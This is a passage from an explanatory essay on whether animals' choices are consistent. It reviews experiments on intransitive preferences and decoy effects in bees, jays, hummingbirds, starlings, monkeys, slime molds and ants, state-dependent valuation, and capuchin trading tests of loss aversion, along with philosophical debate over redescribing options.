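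Fixed values also rule out cycles, since they always produce a transitive ranking. But a cycle in a group's average choices does not show that any individual has one. If one bee ranks three flowers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three bees prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, although each bee is consistent. Experimenters therefore have to test every pair on the same individual. Even then, they are averaging over many visits, and a single bee that kept switching between these three rankings would produce the same cycle.

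Because animals rarely choose the same way every time, researchers use two versions of transitivity. Suppose an animal chooses A over B, and B over C, more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires its preference for A over C to be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two.

### Cycles in honeybees and gray jays

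*Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), by Sharoni Shafir, describes an experiment in which 15 bees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. This cycle is evidence that those bees compared the flowers with each other rather than valuing each one separately. The other 12 bees' choices fit either explanation.

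In 1997 the ecologist Tom Waite tested 12 wild gray jays in Ontario, which collect food and store it in trees for the winter. Each time, a jay chose which of two wire-mesh tubes to hop into, and the tubes held two of three options: one raisin 28 centimeters inside, two raisins at 42 centimeters, or three raisins at 56 centimeters. Going deeper presumably made it harder to escape a predator. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

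On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71 percent of the time and two over three 82 percent of the time, but one over three only 48 percent of the time. If each option had a fixed value to the birds, the preference for one over three should have been at least as strong as the other two, but it was the weakest in all 12 birds. The evidence for actual cycles is weaker. Five jays chose three raisins over one in more than half of their choices, and the margin was statistically significant for three of those birds, but none of these results remained significant after correction for testing 12 birds.

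The jays may have followed a simple comparative rule, going deeper only when the other tube held a lot more food. One extra raisin may not have been enough, while two sometimes were. The rule is inconsistent because the extra depth increased along with the extra food. A jay that did not find one extra raisin worth another 14 centimeters should not have found two worth another 28.

An animal trying to get food as fast as possible can also violate transitivity. Alasdair Houston showed in 1997 that if such an animal sometimes makes mistakes, it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Time spent on one item is lost to later choices, and how much food the animal forgoes in that time depends on which options it will meet again. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) adds that the options available now can indicate what will be available soon. An animal that uses this information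 can violate both transitivity and independence while maximizing its rate of food gain. In these models, a raisin's value depends on the other options, so a jay that ranks raisins inconsistently may still have consistent aims.

### Decoys that help the option they resemble

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, tested both species with decoys. The bees chose between a flower 40 millimeters deep with 2 microliters of sugar water and one 50 millimeters deep with 3 microliters. Half the bees were also offered a decoy 100 millimeters deep with 3 microliters. This decoy is worse than the 50-millimeter flower because it is deeper and holds no more, but it is not worse than the 40-millimeter flower in every respect because it holds more. The other bees got a decoy 40 millimeters deep with 1 microliter, which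 is clearly worse only than the original 40-millimeter flower.

In both cases, the bees shifted toward the flower that was more like the decoy. The jays also shifted toward the similar option, and they chose it more often in absolute terms, which violates regularity. The bees changed only the ratio of their choices, but a decoy that simply competed with the flower it resembled would be expected to shift that ratio the other way. Hemingway reports a similar result for bumblebees in *Bees have irrational biases when choosing which flowers to feed on*, where adding a low-reward flower made an intermediate one seem relatively better.

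The first results from hummingbirds were less clear. In the 2002 experiment, Bateson and colleagues let 16 wild male rufous hummingbirds drink from wells marked with colored rings. Some wells held 15 microliters of 40 percent sugar solution and others held 45 microliters at 30 percent. The decoy wells held 10 microliters at 35 percent, worse than the 15-microliter wells in both volume and concentration. But the decoy was more concentrated than the 45-microliter wells, so the researchers expected it to push the birds toward the 15-microliter wells.

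The opposite happened. When the decoy was present, the share of visits to the 15-microliter flower fell from 41 to 28 percent, while the 45-microliter flower's share fell only from 59 to 54 percent. These averages violate independence but not regularity. In seven birds, one of the original flowers gained visits after the researchers added the decoy, but the gains ranged from 1 to 9 visits in 100, and any one of them could easily be due to chance.

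Bateson and colleagues consider the change in the ratio incompatible with absolute evaluation, but they also point out that the flowers varied much more in volume than in concentration, so the birds may have attended only to volume. The decoy was close in volume to the 15-microliter flower and may simply have taken visits from it. This could also happen if the birds valued each flower absolutely but those values fluctuated.

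A follow-up, *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2003), used two flowers with about the same amount of sugar, one holding 20 microliters at 40 percent and the other 40 microliters at 20 percent. The experimenters then added one of two decoys. One held 10 microliters at 30 percent, which was lower in both volume and concentration than the more concentrated flower. The other held 30 microliters at 10 percent, which was lower in both than the larger-volume flower. This time each decoy increased the birds' preference for the flower that was better than it in both respects.

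This effect could arise if animals compare flowers by their rank on each attribute. With only the two original flowers, each ranks first on one attribute and second on the other. Adding the decoy of 10 microliters at 30 percent drops the larger flower to third in concentration, while the more concentrated flower remains first in concentration and second in volume. The more concentrated flower now has the better overall rank. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* instead attributes violations like these to differences in hunger.

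### Mixed results in monkeys and consistent starlings

Hemingway (2021) notes that researchers have also found decoy effects in frogs and fish, but the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood. In a 2015 experiment, for example, rhesus monkeys had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They did better when a third, smaller rectangle had the same orientation as the larger one, and worse when it had the same orientation as the other. But this task has a correct answer, so the errors may reflect how the monkeys saw the shapes rather than what they preferred. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, report that similar experiments on people have had inconsistent results, with some decoys pushing choices the other way.

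In *Exploring Decoy Effects on Computerized Task Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Parrish, Afrifa and Beran (2018) tested whether decoys changed six monkeys' preferences between two computer games. In one game, a monkey used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, and in the other it matched pictures. Each game had its own icon, and success earned a food pellet. The decoys were versions of the same games in which the same reward took longer to earn. Neither decoy had a consistent effect on how the monkeys chose between the original games.

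This negative result is weaker than it looks. One monkey chose the picture game over its slower version only 55 percent of the time, so it may not have learned which icon was worse. Parrish and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the monkeys, new icons and stricter training. The monkeys now mostly avoided the decoys, and the decoys again had no general effect. But three of the monkeys strongly preferred one of the original games, which left little room for a decoy to change their choices.

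Experiments with capuchin monkeys have also produced conflicting results. In 2017, Cohen and Santos found no decoy effect with foods or with juices of different sweetness. The 2024 paper *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* reports that decoys shifted capuchins' food choices, even when the monkeys could not select the decoy. An unavailable decoy cannot take choices away from the other options, so this is good evidence that the monkeys were comparing the options.

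Starlings, by contrast, have behaved as absolute evaluation predicts. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward* (2013), Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik trained the birds with either five options that differed in the delay before food or six that differed in its probability. The birds then chose among two or three options at a time. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and adding a third option did not change their preference between the other two. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports that mice's choices also satisfied transitivity when the options differed in volume or in probability.

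The starling tests varied only one attribute at a time. An animal that compares delays will pick the shorter one in every pair, so its choices will be transitive too. The bees and jays had to trade one attribute against another, and comparing attributes separately can lead to contradictory choices in such cases. The starling results are therefore better evidence against decoy effects in general than against comparative evaluation of more complicated options.

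The time an animal takes to choose can help distinguish the two kinds of evaluation. Suppose a starling takes 1 or 3 seconds to respond to a good option presented alone, and 2 or 4 seconds to respond to a poor one. If it evaluates the options separately and takes whichever triggers a response sooner, it will pick the poor option from a pair only when the poor option would take 2 seconds and the good one 3. Its responses to the poor option will therefore average 2 seconds in pairs, but 3 seconds when that option is alone. If the starling has to compare the options first, it should take longer to choose from a pair than to respond to a single option. *Choosing fast and simply*, a later study by Monteiro and others, concludes from tests of this kind that starlings value options in parallel, without comparing them when they choose.

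### A slime mold without neurons

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It spreads out as a visible mat and searches for food with a network of tendrils. It has no neurons, so if it shows decoy effects, they don't require a brain.

Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested this in an experiment published in 2011. Slime molds avoid light, so Latty and Beekman offered them foods that differed in both quality and exposure to light, such as a richer food in the light and a poorer one in the dark. The slime molds' choices between pairs of options formed a consistent ranking without cycles. But when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior option, starved slime molds chose one of the original options much more often than before, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*. Latty and Beekman concluded that the organism evaluates options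 by comparing them with one another.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina, Latty and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation that does not require comparing options. When a slime mold finds food, it builds tubes to it, and greater flow through a tube thickens the tube, which increases the flow further. In the paper's model, commitment to each option grows in this way, and the options differ only in quality. If the feedback is weak, commitment spreads almost evenly, and in one example the best of three options gets only 36 percent. Above a critical strength, most of the commitment ends up on a single option, which may be an inferior one that got an early lead by chance.

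That critical strength increases with the number of options, so a third food can change how often the slime mold settles on the best one, even if nothing in the cell compares the foods. A menu effect is therefore weaker evidence that an organism compares its options. But the model does not explain every decoy effect. It describes each option with a single number for quality, so it cannot represent a decoy that is similar to one option but not another, as in the experiments on bees and hummingbirds.

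### Ant colonies that resist decoys

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rock crevices, and the whole colony has to move when its nest is damaged. In 2009 Edwards and Pratt published an experiment in which colonies chose between two nest sites, each better than the other in some respects. Adding a third, unattractive site did not change the colonies' preference between the two. In Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Pratt says the researchers had expected the ants to behave irrationally.

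Colonies might have resisted the decoy because it was too weak to affect any ant. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested this in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* by giving the same difficult choice to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which unattractive decoy they had encountered, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same. The decoys were therefore strong enough to affect individual ants, and something about how a colony chooses removed the effect.

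*Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a colony moves to a new nest. Scouts search for sites, and a scout that finds a suitable one leads a nestmate there, which is called tandem running. The nestmate inspects the site for itself and may then recruit others. Scouts recruit at a higher rate to better sites, so the number of ants grows faster there. Once the number inside reaches a threshold called a quorum, scouts switch from leading nestmates one at a time to carrying them and the brood, which is much faster. The better site usually reaches the quorum first and so gets most or all of the colony.

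In this system, most ants need to know only one site. Suppose 90 scouts divide evenly between two sites, and 60 percent of visitors accept site A while 40 percent accept site B. A then has 27 supporters and B has 18. If a poor third site draws 30 of the scouts, leaving 30 each for A and B, A has 18 supporters and B has 12. The decoy has reduced both numbers without changing their ratio, because no scout compared A or B with it. Recruitment and the quorum then turn A's lead into a move by the whole colony. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) uses a model to show that ants can make good collective choices if each one accepts a site that is good enough and otherwise keeps searching.

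Recruitment is also a form of positive feedback, so it could in principle produce menu effects like the slime mold's. Nicolis and colleagues argue that it doesn't here because tandem running is slow and provides only weak feedback. On this account, being a group does not by itself protect a colony from decoys, and a species with stronger recruitment feedback might be more easily swayed.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, applied the timing test from the starling research to ants. They offered isolated ants and whole colonies a nest with a small entrance, a nest with a large entrance, or both. These ants prefer small entrances. Isolated ants took longer to move when both nests were available, as expected if they were comparing the two. Colonies moved faster with two nests than with one, as expected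 if different ants were evaluating the nests in parallel. Colonies that chose the poorer nest from a pair also did so faster than when it was the only one available. Neither model matched every result, but the difference between isolated ants and colonies fits the decoy findings.

The same division of labor helps colonies choose well when there are many options. Isolated ants usually chose the better type of nest when there was one nest of each type, but came closer to choosing at random when there were four of each. Colonies did equally well in both cases. Workers rarely have to choose a home alone, however, so the isolated ants' mistakes show what happens when one ant has to do a job that evolved to be shared by many.

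### Whose preference it is

A *Temnothorax* colony chooses between nests more consistently than its members do, so its preference cannot simply be the sum of theirs. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) describes a simpler arrangement in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Each worker only accepts or rejects an option, but workers differ in how good an option has to be before they accept it. More workers accept the better option, so it wins by majority.

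If ten ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an option of quality 7 gets seven yes responses and one of quality 4 gets four. Only the ants with thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 respond differently to these two options, and only those with thresholds of 8 and 9 would distinguish an option of quality 7 from one of quality 9. The colony can rank all three options, though no single ant can, because the ants' thresholds differ and a better option therefore gets more yes responses.

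A colony acts on its ranking when the ants move together into one nest and bear the consequences. This makes the ranking more than a statistic like the average over worms that satisfied GARP. That average existed only in the researchers' calculations, and no worm acted on it. If revealed preference applies to whatever makes the choice, it applies here to the colony.

One could also object that a colony has no preference because no ant compares the nests. That standard would also exclude starlings if they value options in parallel and take whichever triggers a response sooner. Isolated ants would meet it because they do compare nests, even though a decoy can reverse their ranking. Comparing options is therefore a separate ability from ranking them consistently, which these ants do better as colonies than alone.

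## Hunger, memory and the redescription of inconsistent choices

A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right afterward, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These choices form a cycle but aren't inconsistent, because the diner's appetite changed between them. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik give this example in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, and argue that some of the cycles and decoy effects in animals may have a similar explanation. Experimenters can tell a person what each option contains, but a bird has to learn this by eating from all of them many times, so a richer set of options also feeds the bird better. If its preferences then change, the cause may be the extra option or the extra food.

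### Controlling what starlings eat

In 2004, Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation on starlings that pecked colored keys for food. Two options offered the same amount of food per second of delay, and two decoys offered half as much. A 60-second pause followed every meal. With the pause included, one decoy supplied four times as much food per minute as the other.

| Option | Units of food | Delay (seconds) | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
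|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

First, ten birds chose only between the large and quick options. The experimenters gave them free food at regular intervals, in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds generally preferred the large option, but more strongly when the free meals were small. They also started pecking sooner in that condition, a sign of hunger that does not depend on their choices.

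Twelve other birds then learned about the real decoys, one at a time. The experimenters gave six of them extra food so that their intake was the same with either decoy. The six birds without extra food again preferred the large option to the quick one more strongly during the weeks with the small decoy, though the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The birds with equal intake showed no detectable difference (*p* = 0.68). Six birds are too few to make this negative result convincing by itself, but changes within sessions support it. In the birds without extra food, the preference for the large option grew faster over a session with the small decoy, as the shortage of food added up, but this did not happen in the birds with equal intake.

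The researchers could also make the birds without supplements look irrational by comparing their two-option choices from the small-decoy period with their three-option choices from the slow-decoy period. The quick option had a larger share when three options were present, which appears to violate regularity. When the researchers compared two-option and three-option choices within the same period, so that the birds had eaten equally well, they found no significant violation. Barnett (2007) also studied how starlings' energetic state affects the consistency of their choices, and found no violations.

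These results show that differences in food intake can produce an apparent decoy effect, but not that they produced the decoy effects in bees and jays, which went in a different direction. Bees and jays shifted toward the option that resembled the decoy. The starlings preferred the large option less when they were living with the slow decoy, even though the slow decoy resembles the large option.

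### What a meal is worth to a hungry bird

Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the starlings' behavior by diminishing benefit, meaning that each extra unit of food helps a hungry bird more than a well-fed one. Suppose the benefit of a bird's reserves is their square root. A hungry bird with reserves of 4 can reach 9 with the large meal or 6 with the quick one, for benefits of 3 and 2.45, a difference of 0.55. A well-fed bird with reserves of 20 can reach 25 or 22, and the difference in benefit is only 0.31. If birds choose the less beneficial meal less often when the difference is larger, the hungry bird will choose the large meal more consistently, although both birds rank it first and differ only in how strongly they prefer it.

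The same reasoning may apply to an experiment that Tom Waite published in 2001. One group of gray jays made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while another group chose between one raisin and one. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimeters inside a tube and three raisins at 70 centimeters. The group that had seen only single raisins was more willing to go deeper into a tube for three. Waite interpreted this as an effect of context on how the jays valued the options. But that group had collected only about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 in the other group, so it had more to gain from a large reward. Giving the single-raisin group 37 extra raisins before the final test would help decide between the two explanations.

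Hunger could also explain the 2002 result in which hummingbirds chose the flowers with 45 microliters of nectar more often when a decoy was present. Schuck-Paim and colleagues calculate that the birds gained 92 joules per second at these flowers, 82 at the 15-microliter flowers and about 60 at the decoys. Given how often the birds visited each type, the decoy lowered their average gain while feeding from about 88 joules per second to 83. A hungrier bird would be expected to favor the richest flower. However, the birds could have made up the shortfall by feeding more often, and it is unclear whether they did.

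The follow-up with hummingbirds is harder to explain this way. Its two decoys contained about the same amount of sugar, yet they shifted the birds' preferences in opposite directions. A need for water does not explain the difference either, because the more dilute decoy already gave the birds extra water and still made them favor the more dilute of the original flowers.

Hunger is an even less likely explanation for a result in worms, which were moving toward smells rather than eating from a richer or poorer set of options. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes worms that preferred one smell to another by about two to one. Adding a third smell reversed this preference, although only about 10 percent of the worms chose the new smell. The paper traces inconsistent choices like this to the way one smell alters a sensory neuron's response to another.

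Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that changes in state explain every inconsistency. They acknowledge that hunger has made animals more impulsive in some experiments and more willing to wait for a large meal in others. A researcher who invokes hunger after seeing the results can therefore explain a shift in either direction. The starling experiment avoided this problem because the birds given free food had already shown which way hunger would shift the preference.

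### Preferring what one met when hungry

Hunger can also affect choices after it has passed. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained 12 starlings to get food from two colored keys. Each bird used one key when it was hungry and the other after it had eaten. The keys gave identical food, and each bird earned the same number of rewards from each, but the birds later preferred the key they had used when hungry. Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, report that starlings show this preference however hungry they are when tested.

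Kacelnik, Pompilio and Spencer Behmer found the same pattern in locusts. According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), locusts that had encountered peppermint-flavored grass when hungry and lemon-flavored grass when less hungry later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the treatments, the locusts preferred lemon, so the flavors themselves cannot explain the result.

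Kacelnik calls this state-dependent valuation. An animal that learns this way values an option by how much it benefited the animal in its bodily state at the time. On the square-root curve, a meal of 5 units raises a hungry bird's benefit from 2 to 3, a gain of 1, but a well-fed bird gains only 0.53. If the bird remembers the gain rather than the amount of food, it will prefer the source it used when hungry. It may even choose a source that gave less food. A meal of 3 units gives the hungry bird a gain of 0.65, so the bird will later prefer that source to one that gave it 5 units when it was well fed. Pompilio and Kacelnik found that starlings likewise preferred a worse option, choosing a source with a longer delay over one with a shorter delay.

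Another possibility is that hungry animals learn faster. The birds in the first experiment earned the same number of rewards from each key, but they may still have formed a stronger association with the one they used when hungry. In that case, they would be choosing the key they had learned about best rather than the one whose food they valued most.

State-dependent valuation differs from responding to present hunger. A bird that chooses a source because its food once relieved severe hunger may be relying on outdated information, whereas a hungry bird that chooses a large meal is responding to what the food will do for it now. Relying on past hunger could still work well in nature if animals tend to need each kind of food in the same circumstances as when they first found it. In the laboratory, experimenters can deliberately break that connection.

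### Options as insurance

Even an animal that always maximizes its chance of survival may choose inconsistently. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that this can happen because an option the animal doesn't choose now may protect it against bad luck later.

Suppose a bird must survive two days and needs one meal a day. Site A has no predators, but the bird finds a meal there only 60 percent of the time. Site B always provides a meal, but predators kill 30 percent of visitors. Site C always provides a double meal, but predators kill 45 percent. A bird that misses its first meal can recover only by eating a double meal the next day. A bird that gets a double meal on the first day can spend the second in safety. The table shows the bird's chance of surviving both days if it makes the best choice on the second day.

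| Sites available | Start at A | Start at B | Start at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 42% | 49% | |
| A and C | 58% | | 55% |
| B and C | | 49% | 55% |
| A, B and C | 64% | 49% | 55% |

The bird should choose B over A, A over C, and C over B, which is a cycle. With all three sites available, it should start at A, so adding C changes its choice from B to A. This also violates regularity. Having C available makes it safer to start at A, because a bird that finds nothing there can still recover the next day.

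*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* models an animal whose other food options may disappear or reappear while it eats. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares such an animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Whether a house is worth buying depends partly on how long the work will take and what other houses the developer could buy. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the biologist Tanya Latty suggests testing the model by training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities.

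Without such tests, researchers can too easily assume that an odd choice is useful in some other setting. *Irrational choice and the value of information* attributes one apparently irrational preference in starlings to a laboratory task that gives them information they cannot use, whereas in the wild information would help them decide what to do next. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* similarly argues that seemingly irrational choices can be adaptive, but leaves open whether the monkeys' biases occur in the wild and how much they affect fitness.

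### When a redescription counts

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the 2014 results were not surprising, because there were more than three options. In the two-day example, starting at A with C in reserve is a different option from starting at A without C. If we list the two separately, the bird ranks all its options consistently by its chance of survival.

Amartya Sen's example of the last apple raises the same issue for people. Someone at dinner takes nothing when only one apple remains, but takes an apple when there are two. These choices violate the usual consistency conditions, although the person is only trying not to take the last apple. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. It is hard to decide when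 an option in one menu is the same as an option in another. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, points out that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide this and have relied on intuition.

Without limits on redescription, no choices could be inconsistent. An animal that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A seems to violate transitivity. But an observer can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Any cycle can be removed in the same way.

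The philosopher John Broome pointed out this problem and proposed a limit. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains it with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He finds cities boring and mountains frightening, but feels it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. For Broome, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Staying home as a coward may therefore be a different outcome from simply staying home.

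Filipović objects that this requires a theory of which preferences are rational, so rationality can no longer be just consistency. If cowardice counts, it is unclear whether feeling silly about staying home should count too. For animals, biologists can use fitness as the standard. Hunger then counts, because it changes how much a meal improves an animal's chance of survival. But this standard comes from evolutionary theory, not from the animal's choices.

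James Dreier proposed a test that relies more on the chooser's own preferences. Maurice can imagine a choice he will never face, between mountaineering and staying home without having turned down a mountain trip. If he would rather stay home, the redescription fits his preferences. Filipović replies that someone with arbitrary circular preferences could also give suitable answers to such questions.

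Experimenters can vary a starling's hunger separately from the options it is offered. Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave birds the decoys' food without the decoys, and equalized intake when the decoys were present. "Food when hungry" therefore refers to a state that researchers can measure and change, and this description predicted choices in new conditions. By contrast, "the large meal when the small decoy is present" only restates the result, because nobody can test it apart from that set of options.

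Measuring an animal's internal state does not always resolve an inconsistency in its choices. Recordings of the worms' sensory neurons, for example, could help predict when a third smell will reverse a worm's preference. But if the only relevant change is the presence of the third smell, the worm's choices are still inconsistent, even though the recordings explain how the inconsistency arises.

In state-dependent valuation, a redescription can predict an animal's choices without making them sensible. Experimenters can control which food source an animal meets when hungry, and the description "food from the source met when hungry" predicts that locusts will reverse their preference if the treatments are swapped. This makes it a useful description of what the animals prefer. By Broome's standard, however, it would probably not justify a starling's choice of a longer delay, because the bird's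 earlier hunger does not improve the food it gets now.

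## Trading experiments with monkeys and apes

The value an animal places on a piece of food may also depend on how much food it saw first or what it already holds. Researchers have tested this mainly by trading with monkeys and apes. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught tufted capuchins, which are South American monkeys, to buy food with metal discs, much as patients had bought goods in the human token economies.

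The subjects were six captive-born adult monkeys that had never traded before. They had ample food and water outside the sessions, so they were trading for treats rather than out of need. Each monkey began a session with 12 tokens. Two experimenters wearing different colors stood on opposite sides of the testing chamber, each with a dish of food in one hand and the other hand open. The monkey put a token in one open hand and got the food from that person's dish. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always turned the same way would have divided its tokens evenly between them.

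### The budget test

Three of the monkeys took part in a compensated price change. For each one, the researchers first found a food that it regularly bought alongside apples. At first, one token bought one piece of either food. The researchers then offered two pieces of apple per token and cut the allowance to nine or ten tokens, roughly enough to buy what the monkey had bought before. At each set of prices, they waited until the monkey's spending had varied by no more than one token for five sessions.

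| Monkey | Other food | New allowance (tokens) | Share spent on apples before | Share spent on apples after | Apple pieces before | Apple pieces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | Gelatin | 10 | 47% | 69% | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| NN | Grapes | 10 | 42% | 64% | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| AG | Gelatin | 9 | 51% | 50% | 6.1 | 9.0 |

All three monkeys bought more apple, and their average choices satisfy GARP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of random behavior would also satisfy it. One monkey, AG, spent half its tokens on apples at both prices, so it either had a utility function that implies constant spending shares or was ignoring the prices.

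The test was also easy to pass. FL's old basket would have cost about 9.2 tokens and NN's about 9.5, so an allowance of ten left both slightly richer. Their old and new budget lines cross at four pieces of apple, so they could have violated GARP only by spending a fifth or less of their tokens on apples. For AG, the limit was a third. Three monkeys picking random points on the new lines would all pass about 43 percent of the time. The shift of 22 percentage points in FL's and NN's spending is better evidence that they responded to the price, but a monkey simply drawn to the fuller dish would have done the same.

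### Gains and losses with the same payoff

The researchers dropped AG, which had become unresponsive, and tested FL, NN and three other monkeys using only apple. One experimenter always showed one piece and the other always showed two. After taking a token, an experimenter now sometimes added a piece to the dish or removed one before handing over the food. All the monkeys did the three tests in the same order, and the results come from each monkey's last 60 trades in each test. In the table, "one or two" means an equal chance of either.

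| Test | Trader showing one piece gave | Trader showing two pieces gave | Trades with the one-piece trader | Range across monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | One | One or two | 13% | 5–22% |
| Bonus or loss | One or two | One or two | 71% | 68–78% |
| Certain loss | One | One | 79% | 73–87% |

In the better-gamble test, the monkeys chose the trader who gave more food on average. In the bonus-or-loss test, the two traders gave the same amounts with the same probabilities, but the monkeys favored the one whose second piece came as a bonus. This is reference dependence, which means judging an outcome against a starting point, here the amount first shown. Attraction to the fuller dish cannot explain the result, because the monkeys chose the emptier one. They also had to overcome what they had learned in the better-gamble test, where the fuller dish was the better choice.

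Chen and colleagues argue that the monkeys were also loss-averse, meaning that a loss affected them more than an equal gain. Suppose a bonus piece is worth *G* more than an ordinary piece, and seeing a piece removed lowers a trade's value by *L*, beyond the value of the missing food. The one-piece trader's advantage is then *G*/2 + *L*/2 in the bonus-or-loss test, where each event happens half the time, and *L* in the certain-loss test. If the monkeys favored the one-piece trader more strongly in the certain-loss test, *L* must be greater than *G*.

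The difference between 71 and 79 percent was significant for the five monkeys together (*p* = 0.023), but not for any single monkey. Every monkey did the certain-loss test last, so the stronger preference in that test may also reflect more practice at avoiding the fuller dish.

Chen and colleagues roughly estimated that capuchins give losses about the same weight relative to gains as people do, around 2.5 to 1. The data hardly constrain this ratio. A standard logistic model, which converts differences in value into choice shares, gives a ratio of about 2.8 for the pooled results. The ratio would be about 7 if the share in the bonus-or-loss test had been 68 percent instead of 71, and about 1.7 if it had been 74 percent.

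### Whether delay explains the losses

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) attributed the capuchins' choices to differences in how long the food took to arrive, and reported three experiments with monkeys and people that fit this explanation. The explanation works well for the certain-loss test, in which the one-piece trader handed over the dish as it was, while the two-piece trader first had to take a piece away. If that delay reduced the food's value by a fifth, the two-piece trader's offer was worth 0.8 times the other's.

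Delay is a weaker explanation for the bonus-or-loss test, in which one trader added a piece half the time and the other removed a piece equally often. If delay cut the food's value by a fifth, the bonus trader's offer of one piece at once or two pieces late was worth an average of (1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.3. The other trader's offer of two pieces at once or one piece late was worth an average of (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4. Delay should therefore have made the monkeys favor the trader they avoided. It could explain their choices only if removing a piece took much longer than adding one, enough to cut the food's value by more than two fifths. That seems unlikely, because the experimenters dropped removed pieces into a container under the table and took bonus pieces from an identical one.

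Delay is therefore a serious alternative explanation to loss aversion, because the argument for loss aversion depends on the certain-loss test. It is a weaker alternative to reference dependence.

### Later framing tests

People tend to avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of gains and to seek it when the same choice is described in terms of losses. Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos (2011), in *The evolution of decision-making under risk*, tested capuchins for this pattern, known as the reflection effect. According to *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014), a safe trader always gave two pieces of food, and a risky one gave either one or three. In the loss condition both traders first showed three pieces, and in the gain condition both showed one. The monkeys preferred the risky trader in the loss condition and, less strongly, the safe trader in the gain condition.

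This result only partly answers the delay objection. The safe trader had to alter the dish every time, but the risky one only half the time. Suppose again that altering a dish delayed it and so reduced its value by a fifth. The safe option would then be worth 1.6 in both conditions, while the risky option would be worth 1.9 in the loss condition and 1.7 in the gain condition. Delay alone would not make the monkeys avoid risk in the gain condition, but delay combined with a mild general dislike of gambling would produce the results in both conditions.

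An experiment on starlings avoids this problem because nobody altered the food in front of the birds. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes how Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) accustomed starlings to getting either one pellet or seven for a peck. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an equal chance of two or six. Like the capuchins, they were more willing to gamble when the outcomes were smaller than they were used to. Hunger should have the opposite effect, since birds used to seven pellets are probably better fed and have less need to gamble.

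In 2015 Krupenye, Rosati and Hare reported framing effects in chimpanzees and bonobos. Kanngiesser and Woike (2016), in *Framing the debate on human-like framing effects in bonobos and chimpanzees*, summarize the experiment and criticize its conclusions. The apes chose between peanuts and a fruit option of about the same average value. In the gain condition, the experimenter showed one piece of fruit and added a second piece half the time. In the loss condition, the experimenter showed two pieces and took one away half the time. The apes chose the fruit more often in the gain condition, and the effect was strongest in males.

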